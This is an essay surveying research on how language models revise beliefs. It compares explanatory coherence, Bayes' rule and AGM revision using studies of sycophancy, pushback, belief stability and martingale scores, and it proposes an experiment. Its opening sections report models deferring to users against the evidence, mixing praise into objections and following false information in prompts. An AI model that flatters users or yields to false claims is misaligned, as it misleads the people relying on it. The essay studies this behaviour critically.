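Deference to the user is the main alternative to coherence as an explanation for how language models respond to corrections. Researchers call it sycophancy when it goes against the evidence. Kumaran and colleagues reduced its influence by attributing the advice to another model and stating that model's accuracy. Gemma still overreacted, so deference to the user is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gemma may instead have learned from conversations that a challenge usually means its answer was wrong.

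Another method is to keep a false statement the same and change what the user asks for. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements in five languages. The user either asked whether the statement was true or mentioned it while asking for study materials or academic papers. Most of the models objected less often when asked for materials than when asked to judge the statement, although the Qwen 3.5 models showed little difference. Overall, 65.3% of the replies to requests for materials contained an objection.

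In the other replies, the models may have raised no objection because they were doing the task, not because they were deferring to the user, since someone who asks for search terms has not asked for a correction. The wording of the replies is stronger evidence of sycophancy, because 29.4% of them mixed objections with praise or confirmation. Models also objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than when the user attributed it to a friend. This may be reasonable, since textbooks are usually more reliable, but here the models could often recognise the statement as false whatever its source.

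Asking models to correct misinformation doesn't solve the problem either. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested each model on questions it could otherwise answer correctly, with false information added to the user's prompt. When instructed to correct any misinformation, the models did so only 48.25% of the time and followed the false information 31% of the time. The instruction reduced accuracy for at least one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Since the models had permission to disagree, reluctance to contradict the user is a less likely explanation. The false information may have influenced them in the same way as the overridden day of the meeting.

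A model could pass many tests of sycophancy by never changing its mind. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) therefore tests how models track users' beliefs, rather than their own, both when those beliefs should change and when they should not. It uses simulated conversations that continue over 10 to 50 sessions. In some sessions, the user's opinion changes because of new evidence, and the model has to recognise the change. In others, there is no new evidence, and the test is whether the model nudges the user towards a different opinion. Among seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, those that adapted most to the user were poor at resisting drift, while those that relied more on facts missed legitimate changes of mind.

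The same two-sided design would work for a model's own beliefs. Besides comparing bare objections with better explanations, an experimenter could include cases in which the model should keep its original answer, as in Park and colleagues' selection task. Both a model that gave way to every objection and one that never did would then fail some of the cases.

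## Do language models update by Bayes' rule, by logic or towards coherence?

Many of the results so far fit more than one account of belief change. The accounts differ most clearly on prediction 5, that reaching a conclusion changes how a model rates evidence unrelated to what prompted it. Such a change violates Bayes' rule, and the AGM rules would not produce it.

### One update in odds form

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether language models update as Bayes' rule requires. In one of their items, a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers" and then names a favourite author, who might be Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. For two rival hypotheses, Bayes' rule is simplest in odds:

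posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

Suppose that before the remark the model gives Shakespeare twice the probability of Austen, so the odds for Austen are 1 to 2. Suppose it also assigns the remark a probability six times as high when the speaker has just named Austen as when the speaker has named Shakespeare. The odds for Austen should then become 6 × 1/2, or 3 to 1.

Imran and colleagues obtained the prior, the likelihood and the posterior from separate runs of the model, then compared the expected update with the observed one. The expected update is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, here ln 6 = 1.79. The observed update is the change in the logarithm of the odds. If the model's odds for Austen rise only to 1.5 to 1, they have tripled, and the observed update is ln 3 = 1.10. The researchers calculated the correlation between expected and observed updates, called the Bayesian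 Coherence Coefficient (BCC), over 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and preceding conversation, and fitted a line through the updates. A perfect Bayesian would have a BCC of 1 and a line with a gradient of 1.

| Family | Billions of weights | BCC, smaller and larger model | Gradient, smaller and larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.35, 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12 | 0.51, 0.68 | 0.34, 0.40 |
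| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10.3 | 0.59, 0.69 | 0.30, 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8.0 | 0.66, 0.74 | 0.38, 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 14.8 | 0.67, 0.74 | 0.39, 0.48 |

The BCC rose with model size (its correlation with the logarithm of size was 0.906) and with scores on four of six standard tests of ability. An earlier study found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, possibly because it measured the size of errors rather than a correlation.

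The BCC is a correlation, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a BCC of 1. The gradients show that the models moved too little. With the larger Llama model's gradient of 0.46, a likelihood ratio of 6 has the effect of one of 6^0.46 = 2.3, so the odds for Austen would rise to about 1.1 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Imran and colleagues suspect that the shortfall has to do with the evidence phrases, which were much less probable than the names. Random error in the estimated likelihoods would also lower the gradient.

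These results don't favor Bayes' rule over coherence. A taste for Austen would explain a preference for social observers, so ECHO also predicts the direction of the update. The updates were small, which is slight evidence against a coherence shift, because such a shift turns weak leanings into strong ones. But each item includes few other beliefs to bring into line, which could also keep the updates small. The models had also only been pre-trained, so the test measured their predictions about an imagined speaker.

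Later work on probability gives less support to the view that models update by Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models on two tasks, one of which has a correct posterior that can be calculated exactly. Without written reasoning, the models did not update accurately or stay consistent. The stronger models mostly followed the rules of probability within one dialogue but often broke them across separate conversations. Some of the consistency within a dialogue may arise because a model's earlier answers are in its context and it can match later ones to them. Any test of backward influence has to exclude this possibility.

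Inconsistent answers might still come from consistent beliefs. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) considers accounts in which a reasoner estimates a probability by drawing a few mental samples. With n samples and a true credence of p, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n, which is largest at p = 0.5. With ten samples, the standard deviation is 0.16 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. Language models' repeated judgments varied most in the middle of the scale, as this account predicts.

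### Which rules of revision models break

*AGM-Bench* tests models against AGM's rules, called postulates, in 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. The table gives the usual meaning of the six postulates the benchmark covers and whether ECHO satisfies them.

| Postulate | What it requires | Does ECHO obey it? |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The believer accepts the new proposition | No, it can reject an observation |
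| Consistency | The revised beliefs don't contradict one another | Not always |
| Inclusion | The believer adds only what follows from the old beliefs and the new one | No, it can accept an explanation that doesn't follow |
| Vacuity | If the new proposition contradicts nothing, every old belief stays | No, a better explanation can displace an old one |
| Extensionality | Equivalent wordings have the same effect | Yes, if they share one unit |
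| Preservation | Unrelated beliefs stay | Yes, if no links connect them to the new one |

All seven language models satisfied success and consistency at high rates but systematically violated inclusion and preservation. We would expect a reasoner who infers explanations to violate inclusion, since an explanation usually goes beyond what the evidence implies. But a model that made careless inferences would also violate it. The other results fit ECHO poorly, because ECHO can reject new information and leaves unconnected propositions alone.

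The benchmark also covers the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, which concern several revisions in a row. One requires that if a later report contradicts an earlier one, the believer ends up with the same beliefs as if she had received only the later report. For example, if a meeting is moved from Thursday to Monday, she should keep no beliefs that depended on it being on Thursday. After repeated revisions, the models often kept information that had been retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't logically affect. The second error resembles the one Park and colleagues found, when models gave up choices that still had good support. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on a single revision, but their performance fell faster over several.

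These totals don't show whether the dropped beliefs had anything in common. The violations would be evidence for coherence if models mostly dropped beliefs that explained something the new information explained better, but evidence only of error if they dropped beliefs at random. Sorting the dropped beliefs this way would take little extra work.

*DERELAB* (2026) studies reasoning with rules that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly", which classical logic handles badly. It compares how models respond to evidence for and against their current conclusion. Confirmation bias was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. This is consistent with a coherence shift, but also with a simple tendency to keep the current conclusion. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, by contrast, Gemma 3 12B overreacted to an adviser who disagreed. Models may respond differently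 to a conflicting fact in a puzzle than to someone telling them they are wrong.

### Beliefs that survive supposing something else

AGM treats beliefs as either held or not held, while Bayes' rule deals with degrees of belief, or credences. One way to connect them is to say that a person believes whatever she gives a credence above some threshold. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb added that her credence should stay above the threshold when she supposes that another proposition is true, whichever one it is, as long as she doesn't reject it.

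*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) turns this requirement into a score. The score for a belief P, called its graded stability, covers every other proposition x that the model doesn't disbelieve. It is the fraction of these propositions for which the model's credence in P, given x, stays above the threshold. If the credence stays above the threshold for 88 of 100 propositions, the stability of P is 0.88.

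A model might give the same credence to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway". If it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief that Oslo is in Norway is less stable, because supposing that Oslo is in Sweden should undermine it.

Dies and colleagues used probes to sort statements into true, false and neither, then applied another probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P". They tested 12 chat models with 3 to 72 billion weights on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. The resulting probabilities almost never satisfied the rules of a three-valued probability theory, but the violations were small. The median correction needed was between 1.5 and 6.2 percentage points per probability.

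Credence explained less than half of the variation in stability (a median R² of 0.39 to 0.47). The same statements tended to be unusually fragile for their credence across models, so the rest of the variation was not only noise. But the models shared the same statements and probing method, which could produce some of that agreement.

To test whether stability predicts resistance to challenge, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs with similar credences but different stabilities. The model judged each statement true or false and was then given three objections. The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The effects were small, with median differences of 0.011 to 0.026 in average movement per objection. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one.

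This is modest evidence that stability helps predict how much a belief will move, beyond what credence already predicts. It doesn't show that stability is the better predictor, because matching the pairs removed most of the differences in credence. To compare the two, researchers would have to use both to predict movement in unmatched beliefs. The study's measure of movement also treats gains and losses in confidence alike, so a belief held more confidently after a challenge would look less resistant.

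Graded stability differs from explanatory coherence because it gives every supposition equal weight. Supposing that Surat is in India should not change a model's credence that Oslo is in Norway. If it lowers that credence, irrelevant text is probably distracting the model. An ECHO version would separate suppositions that explain P, or compete with it, from the rest. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) comes somewhat closer to explanatory coherence by using the model's answers about neighbouring facts to judge how structured a belief is, though those facts need not explain one another either.

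### Credence that moves without evidence

Suppose a juror has a credence of 0.6 that the defendant is guilty and is about to read a laboratory report. She can't reasonably expect the report to raise her credence on average, because she would then already have a reason to raise it. If there is an even chance that the report will take her to 0.8, it must otherwise take her to an average of 0.4. A credence with this balance has the martingale property:

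expected future credence, given what she knows now = present credence.

A Bayesian's credence should not change without new evidence. In a coherence shift, however, a slight leaning grows, as it did in Holyoak and Simon's simulated student. If leanings reliably grow, anyone who knows which way a person leans can predict the next change, which violates the martingale property.

The people in the libel experiment are harder to judge by this test. Students who decided for Quest had moved towards Quest, but the researchers grouped students by their final verdicts, which nobody knew at the start. If someone starts with a credence of 0.6 in guilt, then becomes certain of guilt in 60% of cases and of innocence in the other 40%, her average final credence is still 0.6. She satisfies the property even though she moves towards guilt in every case where she convicts.

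He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, therefore predicted each change from the belief that came before it:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error.

The martingale score, M, should be 0 for a Bayesian. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. The effect can accumulate. If M is 0.1 and a belief of 0.5 stays where it is, a belief of 0.6 reaches 0.66 after five steps.

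He and colleagues applied the score to the written reasoning of six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models forecast events, assessed opinions from an internet debating forum and decided whether a conference should accept scientific papers. GPT-4o read each reasoning step and estimated the belief it expressed. The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instruction. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Instructions to think critically hardly helped, with an average score across all experiments of 0.072, compared with 0.075 without special instructions.

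Random error in measuring the first belief can't explain a positive score. A first reading that was too high by chance would usually be followed by a lower one, which pushes the score below zero. A more likely problem is that a model already favours a conclusion but words its first step tentatively, so its expressed belief rises while its real belief stays the same. The growing confidence might also be justified, if the model's first guesses were more accurate than its initial confidence implied. The forecasts count against this explanation, because scores further from zero went with less accurate predictions. He et al. could not establish the same link for decisions about papers.

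The pattern for forecasts changed when two copies of a model debated an event from opposite sides, and none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. When the copies debated papers, 11 of the 18 scores were still significantly positive.

This is the best evidence so far that written reasoning lets a model settle towards a conclusion, as ECHO does over many rounds. But *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models' beliefs before and after written reasoning were highly correlated, and suggests that the reasoning often rationalises the first belief. A belief that doesn't change satisfies the martingale property even if the reasoning is poor. The same study found that when the evidence was balanced, models kept their prior belief more often if the supporting evidence came first, which counts against prediction 6.

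In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler case without reasoning. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers visible, and read the probability of each option directly from the model. Averaged over many runs, the probabilities drifted for about five answers and then steadied. This drift in the average breaks the martingale property, since the model had received no new information. Showing the model some of its own independent answers at the start reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning it to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

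The steady state was not necessarily accurate. On common-sense questions, the answers the model settled on were right 50.0% of the time, compared with 78.0% when the researchers asked once. Starting with five independent answers restored accuracy to 78.0%. "Coherence" in the paper's title means the martingale property, which is much weaker than explanatory coherence and does not by itself make a model Bayesian.

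An urn containing three red balls and two blue ones shows how weak the martingale condition is. Whenever someone draws a ball, they return it with another of the same colour. The probability of red starts at 0.6. A red draw raises it to 4/6 and a blue draw lowers it to 3/6, so its expected value after one draw is still 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6. A model that repeated its earlier answers in proportion to how often it had given them would pass the martingale test while becoming more and more fixed on whatever it happened to answer first.

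Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *The α-Law of Observable Belief Revision in Large Language Model Inference*, offer another way to measure a shift. They describe the revised probability of each answer as proportional to

(earlier probability × strength of the evidence)^α.

Bayes' rule is the case where α is 1. With neutral evidence, an α of 1.1 raises odds of 9 to 1 to 11.2 to 1, as in a coherence shift, while an α of 0.9 lowers them to 7.2 to 1. Farmer and colleagues prove that repeated revision is stable in the long run only if α is below 1. Estimating α from a revision without new evidence would show whether a model's existing leanings grow or fade.

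### Has anyone tested backward influence?

All these measures track belief in a single proposition, whereas Holyoak and Simon found that ratings of several arguments moved together. To look for the same effect in a language model, a researcher has to measure its opinions of the evidence before and after it reaches a conclusion.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this question. The researchers gave six small models facts about, for example, a university student and asked how likely the student was to drop out. In a fresh conversation, they gave the same facts with the costs of two possible mistakes, and asked for both a probability and a decision. If unnecessary support costs 100 and missing a dropout costs 1,000, the model should offer support whenever the probability is above 100 / 1,100, or about 0.09. The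 costs are not evidence of whether the student will drop out. Before the researchers trained the models to ignore the costs when estimating probabilities, mentioning them changed the probabilities by 0.10 to 0.27 more than sampling noise would.

The result resembles the effect of Debbie's bereavement on judgments of whether she had cheated, because in both cases something irrelevant to the facts changed beliefs about them. But the study measured the size of the changes, not whether they favoured the chosen action. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. A network that had settled would have made the two agree. When the models reasoned in writing, three of the six contradicted themselves only 5% to 8% of the time.

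Other studies come close by having a model commit itself to a position first. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin. Its attitude to him then moved towards the side it had argued, and moved much further if the researchers had appeared to let it choose that side. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), by contrast, a minimal simulated person built on a language model showed no change of attitude in any condition. GPT-4o may also have just been continuing the arguments in its essay.

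*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) cites earlier work in which models distorted their ratings of neutral features to favour an option they had chosen. This resembles a coherence shift, but concerns the merits of options rather than evidence for a claim. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), models played doctors, and one became more committed to a diagnosis after having to justify it. The paper remarks that the model "appears to seek coherence", but does not test whether the model's view of the individual symptoms changed. *Capturing Human Cognitive Styles with Language* (2025) uses a coherence-shift experiment about choosing between job offers, but the models were used to estimate how far people's preferences had shifted.

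*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) suggests that a model's verdict can stay at odds with the evidence it lists. Models listed the evidence for and against a claim and then gave a verdict. On claims with conflicting evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts, and in 18 of those cases its own list included evidence for the other side. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 of 33. The students who judged the libel case came to see most of the arguments as favouring their verdict, whereas these models gave one-sided verdicts despite the opposing evidence they had listed. But the models made their lists before the verdict and did not rate the items again afterwards, so the result does not show whether their view of the evidence changed.

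None of these studies has a model rate the evidence, reach a verdict and then rate the same evidence again. Prediction 5 is therefore untested in the form that Holyoak and Simon tested with people.

### An experiment that would test it

The materials could be 50 invented disputes like the libel case, each with six disputed points and nearly balanced arguments. Neither verdict should be plainly wrong, so that errors caused by a lack of ability don't obscure the result. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in which every option was correct for the same reason, in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*. Each dispute would have two versions that differ in one fact, such as whether the defendant has a record of libel. Before the test, people and the model would separately say which points that fact bears on. At least two points, such as whether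 the internet resembles a newspaper, should be unrelated to that fact.

1. Isolated ratings. The model rates each point five times, each time in a new conversation and in a short story about other people.
2. Verdict. In another new conversation, the model reads one version of the case and decides it, without seeing any earlier ratings.
3. Second ratings. The researcher copies that conversation once for each point and asks about a single point in each copy, so that no second rating can influence another.

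Testing models that reason in writing requires one more precaution, since fresh reasoning could itself change the ratings. Smolin and Wilder dealt with a similar problem by replaying exactly the same reasoning before each question.

The main difficulty is that a model might favour its verdict merely because the verdict is visible in the conversation. Some copies of the conversation should therefore replace the verdict with "xx", as Kumaran and colleagues did with first answers, and others should contain the opposite verdict. Both sets of copies would have to leave out the written reasoning. The table shows how the rating of the newspaper analogy should change.

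| What the model sees before the second rating | Coherence | Bayes' rule | Repeating its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case and its own verdict | Towards the verdict | No change | Towards the verdict |
| The case and "xx" | Towards the verdict it gave | No change | No change |
| The case and the opposite verdict | Pulled both ways | No change | Towards the inserted verdict |

The row with "xx" is the most informative. If the rating of the analogy still changes with the defendant's record when no verdict is visible, copying can't explain the change. Bayes' rule can't explain it either, because the record has no bearing on what the internet resembles. If the rating changes only when the verdict is visible, the model is probably keeping its answers consistent with what it has already written.

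Researchers should count changes towards the verdict as positive and changes away from it as negative, so that random variation averages out. If they average the absolute sizes of the changes instead, random variation inflates the result. By Yamin and colleagues' formula, if single ratings on a scale of 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the first rating is an average of five, sampling alone produces an average absolute change of 0.09. The experiment should also be large, since Holyoak and Simon found no statistically significant effect of Smith's record on the newspaper analogy among their 64 students.
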